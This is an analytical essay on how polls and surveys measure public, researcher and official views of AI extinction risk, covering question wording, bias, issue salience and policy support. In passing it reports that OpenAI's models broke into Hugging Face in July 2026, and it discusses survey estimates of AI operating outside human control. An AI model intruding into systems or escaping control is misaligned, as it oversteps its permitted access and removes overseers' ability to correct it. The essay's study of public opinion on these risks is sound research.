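Rethink Priorities' 4% and YouGov's 46% also come from the same month, but the first is from a ranking question and the second from a rating question. The ranking question asked for a single choice, so it didn't record what people would have put second. If all Americans thought AI was slightly less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, AI would score 0% on that question, no matter how likely they thought it was.

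Letting people choose more than one cause partly fixes this. In August 2025, when YouGov allowed up to three, 16% included AI. Going by the totals, respondents who gave an answer chose about 2.3 causes each, so many people could choose a cause without it being anyone's first choice. Even so, it is much harder for a cause to be chosen from a list with limited choices than to be rated as a concern. Only 2% chose an alien invasion from the 2025 list, though a quarter of Americans had expressed concern about one in 2023.

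Including AI in a list of possible answers raises the share of people who choose it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of Britons would mention AI, compared with about 17% who had picked it from YouGov's list the year before. Most people in the 2024 survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two, so the open question should have produced higher percentages. It did for climate change, which got 58% in the 2024 survey and 38% in YouGov's.

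Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for why AI went the other way. Perhaps people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or perhaps they do think of it but feel silly writing it down, and are reassured to find it among a pollster's options. The American poll of April 2023 offers a little evidence for the second explanation. When asked about other people's beliefs, respondents guessed on average that 18% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, twice the share who said so themselves. Some people may have been hiding their own fears, but it seems to me at least as likely that people are bad at guessing what others think about such an unfamiliar question.

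### Agreeing with a statement

Polls commonly use the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pollsters usually read it out and ask people whether they agree. This format is prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents.

A pollster can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, by putting a statement to half the sample and its opposite to the other half. If a share *a* of people agree with anything, and everyone else agrees with only one of the two statements, the two levels of agreement add up to 1 + *a*, because both halves include people who agree with anything. If 70% agreed with the statement and 45% with its opposite, *a* would be 15%, and real support among everyone else would be about 65%. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much of a result like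 70% is due to acquiescence.

Experts may also be prone to this bias. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with that and also that researchers should be concerned about such risks. Some of them may believe that the risks are real but exaggerated, so the overlap isn't a reliable measure of the bias.

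The answer options also affect the results. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement with the sentence, 11 points less than the AI Policy Institute found, but 12% of its respondents were neutral. Among those who took a side, 69% agreed. If the AI Policy Institute's respondents had less chance to stay neutral, that alone could explain the gap.

It can't explain the result at Harvard. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) put the same sentence to 273 students in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, and only about 40% agreed. Youth may be part of the reason, since Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, though most of them still agreed. The sample had too many computer science students, and students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree, so a balanced sample might have shown even less support.

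At the other extreme, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found 93% agreement among 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, surveyed before the talk began. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public. Agreement with the same wording therefore ranged from about 40% to 93%, depending on who was answering.

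The CAIS statement combines a claim about danger with a claim about priorities, so disagreement with it is also hard to interpret. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason people gave for rejecting it, at 36%, was that other problems deserved priority. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of those thought it might be dangerous in other ways.

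### Answers made up on the spot

Many respondents had probably never considered whether AI will end humanity before a pollster asked. They may give what survey researchers call a pseudo-opinion, an answer they form only because someone wants one. Rethink Priorities warns that its own results may include such answers.

One sign of pseudo-opinions is that people take sides when a survey doesn't make it easy to say they're unsure. AI Impacts compared polls, including two by YouGov on a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. In one, 56% were in favour and 20% against, and the other 24% presumably weren't sure. In the other, 80% were in favour and 19% against, so almost everyone chose a side. If we count only the people who took a side, support in the first poll rises to 74% and most of the difference between the polls disappears.

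Numerical answers can be even less stable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines ordinary percentages. Nobody else seems to have repeated the result, and a person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a reasonable defence of a median of 5% or 15%. It doesn't defend 1%, the most common answer in Rethink Priorities' poll, because such a person might write 1.

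Still, people aren't answering at random. YouGov got the same 46% when it repeated its April 2023 question in a different setting. Many respondents may feel a vague but fairly steady unease, which they express in whatever form the pollster asks for. If so, pollsters can track that unease quite well by repeating a question, even if nobody should take the percentage literally.

### Who chooses the question

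The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, published its 76% figure in the press release for its launch, where it also said it wanted to "gauge and shape public opinion" and use polling to put pressure on lawmakers. Those aims don't make the figure false. YouGov interviewed the voters online, as it does for its own polls, so the gap between this result and YouGov's 44% for "likely" probably comes more from the question than from the sample.

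Sponsors influence polls most by choosing the questions and deciding which results to publicise. The same release reports that 86% of voters believe AI could accidentally cause a "catastrophic event", though its opening lines give the figure as 83%. Almost anyone could agree with that statement, because "catastrophic event" covers everything from a plane crash to extinction, and "could" sets no minimum probability.

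Sponsors don't always get the result that best supports their cause. YouGov found 58% support for a six-month pause on advanced AI research, and Rethink Priorities found 51% after telling people that technology leaders disagreed about the idea. The AI Policy Institute asked about a tougher policy, a legally enforced pause, and published its result even though support was only 49%. In its comparison of the polls, AI Impacts labels the institute an advocacy group and warns that Rethink Priorities and other sponsors may also have agendas.

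Readers can inspect a slanted question only if the sponsor publishes it. Rethink Priorities disclosed that its June 2023 survey contained three more questions about AI, whose results it was withholding for private analysis.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Wording also affects the answers of people who work on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues, reports the best-known survey of this group. In 2023, Grace's team asked 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences to estimate the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each researcher was randomly given one of three versions of the question.

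When the question was about "future AI advances" causing this outcome, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third version, about human inability to control advanced AI causing the outcome, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

Those last figures are inconsistent as probabilities. Any catastrophe caused by people losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the first can't be more likely than the second. The 3.2-point gap between the means is larger than its margin of error, about 2.3 points, and the medians showed the same pattern in 2022. Perhaps mentioning a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

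The researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task varied even more depending on how the question was asked. They put a 50% chance 17 years away when given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when given a year and asked for the probability.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did not ask for probabilities. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

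The team's article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* goes too far. Each respondent could name only one main worry, and no worry reached 11%, so the same reasoning would show that researchers aren't concerned about misinformation or jobs either. The team also counted several related worries separately, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%. The true share is probably lower, because one answer could be counted under up to three headings and some of these answers had nothing to do with extinction.

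The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The Harvard survey shows a similar pattern within one group. About 40% of the students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when Hirabayashi and colleagues asked an open question about their biggest concerns with generative AI, only 9 of the 134 answers they categorised were about extinction, while job loss came up 44 times.

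Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some require respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, and he thinks almost any answer to these questions could support alarming conclusions. He also doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before giving a number. Other critics point to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI.

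Grace replies that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that she has written about the arguments against AI doom. AI Impacts also defends the survey's methods, noting that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median risk estimate of 5%.

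That last result is good evidence that committed worriers aren't responsible for the 5%. It is weaker evidence about the 85% of invited researchers who, like Dietterich, didn't take part. O'Donovan's team had a lower response rate, about 4% counting only the answers it analysed. The three questions on extinction don't include the assumption about future machines, and their medians were still 5% or 10%. Dietterich has a stronger case about the lack of careful analysis, and Grace herself calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable. The survey shows that many researchers don't rule out a catastrophe, but it is a poor guide to how likely one is.

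### What respondents have in mind

Even a well-worded question leaves people to decide what "AI" is and how it might do harm. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* (2026), which repeats an earlier poll, concludes that answers depend on what people take the term to mean. The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of its respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48% of respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey expected the same. Rethink Priorities thinks Monmouth's description may have made people picture a hostile machine, though the two surveys also offered different answer options.

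The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts may also have pictured different outcomes. The question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Nobody knows how much of the median 5% estimate reflects the risk of extinction.

The clearest evidence about the public comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, in which 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% said there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

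If everyone answered both questions, at least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose AI agents as the greater worry. They may also worry about agents, since the question forced a choice. But many of them could be thinking mainly of what people might do with AI, rather than of the uncontrollable machines in most doom arguments.

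## How much does the risk matter to the people who say they fear it?

Only about 7% of the American voters who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity listed AI among their top two issues. This estimate is based on a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reported that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, the remaining 2% did both, which is about 7% of the 27%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be from about 4% to 11%.

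Believers were barely more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue. If 6% of all voters ranked AI highly, and believers made up 2 of those 6 percentage points, the other 4 came from the 73% of voters who didn't call extinction likely. That means about 7% of believers ranked AI highly, compared with 5% or 6% of non-believers, a difference that chance and rounding could easily explain. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly were probably concerned about something other than extinction, such as jobs.

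A voter can care a good deal about AI and still care more about two other things, so The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" is an overstatement.

Still, other rankings also put AI near the bottom. Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters on 11–14 June to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16 (*June 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, level with taxes and drug abuse. The cost of living was a first or second choice for 46%, and political corruption for 29%. In the same survey, 43% expected AI to do humanity more harm than good. Even if everyone who picked AI was in that group, about nine tenths of the group had not picked AI.

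Climate change, another long-term danger, also ranks low. The environment and climate change got 6% in Echelon's poll, although about half of Americans had told YouGov in 2023 that they were at least somewhat concerned that climate change would end the human race.

### Did AI become a bigger issue after September?

The warnings of September 2026 came three months after these polls, so they could have raised AI's rank since then. In October, several news outlets reported that AI had entered the top ten American fears for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey, which asks people how afraid they are of each item on a long list. According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026), 51.9% feared AI harming the political process and 49.7% feared it hurting the economy.

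This was also the first year that Chapman's researchers asked about AI, so the survey can't show that fear of it had grown. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) notes that the researchers collected their data in the spring, so the survey can't reflect the September warnings either. Its rating questions are also a poor measure of salience.

The November midterm elections are a better test. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that on election day, the Associated Press found that about 4 in 10 voters considered the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy. All other issues, including AI, shared the remaining 3 in 10 or so. AI clearly hadn't become the main issue of the election, but the share of voters who considered it the most important could have risen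 from 1% to 5% and still be consistent with these figures.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls also found AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. But people can object to a data center in their town because of its effects on the environment and local resources, without having any view about extinction.

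Far more people name AI as a top concern when pollsters ask about the future. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, the firm behind Politico's poll, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*). The countries and format differ from Echelon's, so the time frame doesn't explain the whole gap between a third and 4%. In June 2026, 74% of American voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, and 15% said it would become less important. The question had no option for "about the same", which probably inflated the 74%.

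### What people want done

Few voters rank AI highly as an issue, but large majorities favour restricting it when a pollster asks about it. How much restriction they support depends heavily on the options the poll offers.

In its September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked people whether AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of the large benefits. Common Dreams reported that 48% of Americans chose the pause, 31% chose to continue, and 22% didn't know.

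Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. A pause was the more popular choice in all six countries, with 45.1% to 50.8% preferring it and 30.6% to 39.8% preferring to continue, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%, according to Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026). Americans were therefore not unusual in wanting a pause, but they were more divided by party. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28% and Trump voters by 44% to 40%, according to The Blaze.

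In the same poll, 63% of Americans rated the risk that AI destroys humanity as moderate or worse. If everyone answered both questions, at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk and still didn't choose a pause.

Some of the 48% might have accepted less than a pause. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options later that month, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

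Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. On 10–11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves that it would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that the 63% were mostly rejecting the unregulated option, which seems right.

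People can also support several policies at once if a survey has them rate each one separately, as the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults did. The firm Bryson Gillette carried it out between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe (Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025)). Among respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

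### Did the questions mention a cost?

Support for a policy means more if respondents know what they might have to give up. The polls differ greatly in this respect.

| Poll | Policy or choice | Result | Cost mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | immediate pause until safety is proven | just under two thirds in favour | none in the policy itself, but respondents had read about AI's benefits |
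| Fox News, December 2025 | careful or rapid development | about 80% careful, 20% rapid | losing the lead over countries like China |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree | none |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | none |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | government safety testing | 59% support, 23% oppose | government influence over companies, slower development |
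| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | shared international safety standards | 55% support, 26% oppose | foreign influence, slower progress while China continues |
| Common Dreams on Politico, September 2026 | pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | benefits of further development |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | independent safety standards | 86% support, 9% oppose | slower AI development |

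The AI Policy Institute's report says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the full wording in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) doesn't support this for the questions comparing a ban, mandatory safeguards and no regulation. Those questions described safeguards as stopping AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, and mentioned no drawback. They also left out any benefit of having no regulation, such as faster innovation. Respondents preferred safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

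Support was lower on other questions in the survey, which did include the critics' case. It was 59% for government testing and 55% for international standards, compared with 82% to 86% for three statements that respondents were asked to agree or disagree with. The 86% was for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which is hard to oppose when the question gives no reason to. But the two sets of questions covered different policies, so the critics' case may not explain the whole difference.

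Most of Quinnipiac's respondents already wanted slower AI development, with 77% saying companies should slow down or stop. So most of the 86% who supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" were not accepting a sacrifice, although this looks like the strongest result in the table. A tougher question would ask them to give up something they value, such as a new medical treatment or a cheaper service.

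People can also support rules for AI without fearing extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is reason enough to want outside standards.

### The wish to stay ahead

Losing ground to other countries is one drawback that many Americans do care about. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. 12% thought the country was ahead of China, and 36% thought China was ahead.

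People often want their country both to lead in AI and to be cautious about it. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). If everyone rated both goals, roughly a quarter of adults or more must have rated both that important. The goals needn't conflict, but they would if staying ahead required releasing systems that nobody had shown to be safe.

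Older Americans are more likely than younger ones both to value American leadership highly and to worry about AI. Pew found that 56% of people 65 and over put great importance on American leadership, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. An older voter may therefore be more worried than a younger one and still less willing to slow down. That would fit Fox News' finding that voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favour a careful pace.

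When pollsters ask people to choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries, most usually choose caution. In a Fox News question that also mentioned falling behind China, respondents favoured careful development by about four to one. Republicans' views are less clear. According to IRTAFAX, nearly half of Trump voters told Public First that the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks, yet a slightly larger share of them preferred a pause to continued development. A politician could use these answers to support either policy, and so has little reason to fear losing votes over AI.

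### Three readings of the gap

One possible reason that people who expect AI to end humanity don't treat it as a top issue is that the belief is shallow, and many who answer "likely" are giving a pseudo-opinion. The Future of Life Institute's survey has some evidence for this. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do, and found that the lowest scorers were more likely not to have thought about its long-term effects. Even so, 70% of the lowest scorers said they were concerned about those effects. In the full sample, 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may have meant that they didn't believe in the danger, but others had probably lost track of the question.

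Shallow belief would also explain why believers in The Argument's survey ranked AI no higher than other voters did, but so would a sincere belief that the catastrophe is far away. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that far more Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years than within ten. Echelon asked about the biggest issue facing the country "today", so a person who expects a disaster in 2070 could sensibly name the cost of living instead.

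Others may believe in the danger but see nothing they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on people, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or should be built only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, yet 67% expected it to be built. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% held both views. Some of them may have expected companies to make it safe first, but a plurality of respondents expected minimal safeguards.

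Voters may also doubt that their vote would help. The Associated Press poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. People who see no difference between the parties on an issue have little reason to base their vote on it, even if they think the stakes are high.

Jain favours a third reading, in which the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and opinion then moves quickly. He compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected the right to abortion until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but he thinks the extent of the damage to Republicans became clear only afterwards. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worries that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters in the same way.

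The comparison has limits, because the end of *Roe* changed the law for millions of people at once and voters knew whom to blame. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, hardly anyone outside the industry would have noticed a difference in daily life. That incident and the September warnings didn't make AI the main issue in November, but a more damaging event might, so Jain's reading could still be right. An issue may not stay prominent, either. In Echelon's June 2026 poll, abortion got 2%, less than AI.

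Each of these readings could be true of different people, and existing polls can't show how many people fit each one. To find out how shallow the belief is, a pollster could interview the same people twice, as Annenberg did for general attitudes to AI, and see how many of those who called extinction likely still do. Instead of using a list that allows only two choices, a pollster could also ask people to choose between invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and healthcare vary at random. If believers rarely gave up a tax cut they wanted for a candidate who promised to control AI, that would show the issue matters little to them.

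Pollsters could easily test whether distance explains the low rankings by asking people when they expect the catastrophe. If it does, those who expect extinction within ten years should rank AI well above those who expect it in a century. To test helplessness, pollsters could tell a random half of the sample about a specific law that experts think would reduce the risk, and then ask everyone to rank the issues. If the half that heard about the law ranked AI higher, helplessness had probably been leading people to rank it lower.

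Testing Jain's reading would require interviewing the same people before and after a serious AI incident. If the incident activates a dormant belief, AI should rise most as a priority among people who had already called extinction likely. If it rises just as much among everyone else, the earlier belief probably made little difference to how people reacted.

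## What do surveys of officials and security professionals find?

In a mid-2026 survey, 111 American national security professionals gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Yet a majority put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within fifty years below 1%. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report both results in *AI and the Future of National Security*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank.

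To find people with experience in fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and diplomacy, IST approached its professional contacts and asked them to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. Of the 350 people it invited, 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in an interview and the rest online. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 to anyone who finished it.

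About 87% of the respondents worked for the US government or had done so. The published results don't separate the two groups, so readers can't tell how many were in office. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said at the launch that many respondents were currently serving. But the under secretaries, assistant secretaries and generals among them had all left their posts. Of those with government experience, 17%, or about 16 people, had worked in Congress, and that includes staff and employees of support agencies as well as members. The survey may therefore include hardly any decision-makers.

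The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, funded the survey and was a partner in the project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) listed a catastrophic loss of control among the subjects to study six months before the first responses came in. IST says its funders don't determine its conclusions.

| Subject of the question | Result |
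| --- | --- |
| year AGI-like systems arrive | median best guess 2032 |
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | median probability 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% gave at least a 5% chance, and 26% gave at least 10% |
| extinction caused by AI within 50 years | a majority gave less than 1% |
| catastrophe risk compared with the most the respondent would accept | at or above the limit for 61% of the 56 people who answered both questions |
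| top three threats from AI to US national security | 72% included hostile misuse, 51% automated disinformation, 39% people gradually ceding agency to AI |

### Ten million deaths is not extinction

Ten million people are about one in 800 people alive. A catastrophe on that scale would be among the worst in history, but humanity would survive it and could recover. A plague that killed 10 million people would count if terrorists had used a chatbot to help make it, even if no AI had escaped anyone's control.

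Respondents ranked this kind of hostile misuse as the top threat. The question somewhat favoured that answer, because it asked about threats to US national security, and many of the respondents have spent their careers thinking about what adversaries might do. Still, the 40% figure is not the share of officials who fear an AI takeover.

IST's respondents were less pessimistic about extinction than other groups. The median American in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll put the chance at about 15% by 2100, and the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 5% for extinction or something similarly bad. The answer format may explain part of the difference. IST's results come in ranges, including "below 1%", and seeing that option can make a very low answer seem normal.

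### What the 33% means

In its press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that 33% of respondents "expected" AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. That is a mistake. The 33% is the median probability respondents gave, so half of them put the chance at 33% or higher.

The press release may be close to correct, though only by luck. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so about a quarter of respondents gave 75% or more, and between a quarter and a half must have thought that loss of control was more likely than not. Tkeshelashvili's remark at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen is harder to defend, since most put the chance near or below 50%.

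It is also unclear what respondents thought would happen. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If respondents had that in mind, many saw a substantial chance of a permanent loss of control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. On a looser reading, a single AI agent that its operators failed to stop would count as a loss of control. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which would count on the loosest reading. If people were picturing different events, that could explain why their answers varied so widely.

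In written comments, some respondents worried less about a sudden failure than about officials gradually losing track of what they had handed over to AI and losing the skills to take it back. Others thought AGI was a useless idea for making policy, or suspected companies of defining it to attract investment.

Experience in government doesn't seem to make forecasting easy. IST asked people for the years by which advanced AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Those years should come in order, but 17 of the 111 respondents gave them out of order, and another two gave them exactly backwards.

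### What the 61% means

IST asked respondents how likely an AI catastrophe was and, separately, how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. It then compared each person's two answers. IST took the idea for this question, its best known, from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge how likely an atomic explosion was to ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on the planet, and whether that risk was small enough to accept.

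Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range, and 39% put it in a lower one. The 61% combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their discussion that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but only 25 people put it in a higher range.

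The nine people who chose the same range twice are hard to classify. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.2% and would accept up to 0.8% has to choose "below 1%" both times. She counts towards the 61%, although her estimate is well below her limit.

A bigger problem is that 35% of respondents set their limit below 1%. If that was the lowest option, anyone who chose it would be counted as "at or above" their limit, however small they thought the danger was. That could account for many of the 34. The result therefore depends at least as much on how much risk respondents will tolerate as on how much they expect.

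The 61% is still meaningful, because a person who will accept almost no chance of 10 million deaths, and can't rule out a small one, has a good reason to want a change of policy. But it doesn't show that most security officials expect a catastrophe, or that most would give up the American lead in AI to avoid one. When IST asked about the balance between speed and safety, 38% of respondents wanted an even balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The 32% is about 35 people, close to the 34 whose estimates reached their limits. The two groups may be largely the same people, but the published results can't confirm it.

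The sample is also small. Even if IST had drawn the 56 people at random, the margin of error would be about 13 points.

### Legislators and civil servants

Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy, commissioned a YouGov survey of British members of Parliament (MPs), published in June 2023. In it, 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). In YouGov polling for the same network with a representative sample of more than 100 MPs, 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, according to Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*.

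A hundred is a respectable sample of 650 MPs. If the sample is random, including this share of MPs multiplies the usual margin of error by √((650 − 100)/649), or about 0.92, reducing it from 10 points to 9. Unlike IST's respondents, all of them held national office when they answered. But the headline results are about optimism, understanding and trust, and an MP could be optimistic about AI in hospitals and still fear that a later system will get out of control. The 23% suggests a further difficulty, since politicians who don't feel they understand AI may have no settled view of its worst risks.

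Surveys of civil servants tend to ask how their organisations use AI. The consultancy EY (2026) asked 200 people who make or influence IT decisions in the US federal government about uses of AI in cybersecurity and the obstacles to them. In the University of Maryland's *AI in Local Gov Survey Summary Report*, based on 634 responses, 5% of local governments gave high priority to developing or using AI, 48% gave it low priority, and 19% gave it none. These figures don't measure concern about AI's risks, since a city manager with no plans to buy AI may think it is dangerous, expensive or of little use.

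### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local officials in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT that November, and 504 in 2023, within six months of the release.

The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to benefit innovation and infrastructure. Many felt they did not know enough about AI to make decisions about it. A majority wanted the government to regulate it. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but by the second wave of the survey most Republicans supported it too.

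With random samples of this size, the overall result would have to change by more than about six points to rule out chance, and the result among Republicans alone would have to change by even more. The timing also doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, because the open letter asking for a pause and heavy news coverage of AI came in the first months of 2023 too.

None of the main sets of questions was about extinction, so the survey can't show whether local officials had started to fear it. Their answers are also more than three years old. They are still a useful record of what a fairly ordinary group of politicians worried about just as the warnings were starting. The worries that stood out were about surveillance and politics.

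### Signatures are not survey answers

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes how the campaign group ControlAI collects signatures from British politicians for a statement on the dangers of AI. About three employees worked directly on outreach to Parliament during 2025 and early 2026, starting with no contacts there. They wrote to politicians, briefed those who would meet, and asked them to sign. They then asked them to make a public statement, and finally to act in Parliament.

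Unlike pollsters, ControlAI's staff are trying to change politicians' views, so a signature at the end of a briefing shows what a politician will endorse after hearing the campaign's case. It is little evidence of what she thought before the briefing, or of what colleagues who were never briefed think.

Signatures also have no obvious denominator. Suppose a campaign writes to 600 politicians, meets 150 of them and gets 90 signatures. It could truthfully report that 60% of the politicians it met signed, or that 15% of those it contacted did. Neither figure is the share of politicians who are concerned. Some of the 60 who met the campaigners and declined may agree with them but avoid signing things, and the 450 it didn't meet may have been hostile or just busy. The conversion rate given for ControlAI leaves out politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began. That makes sense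 for measuring how persuasive the meetings are, but it excludes politicians who were willing to sign without being persuaded in a meeting.

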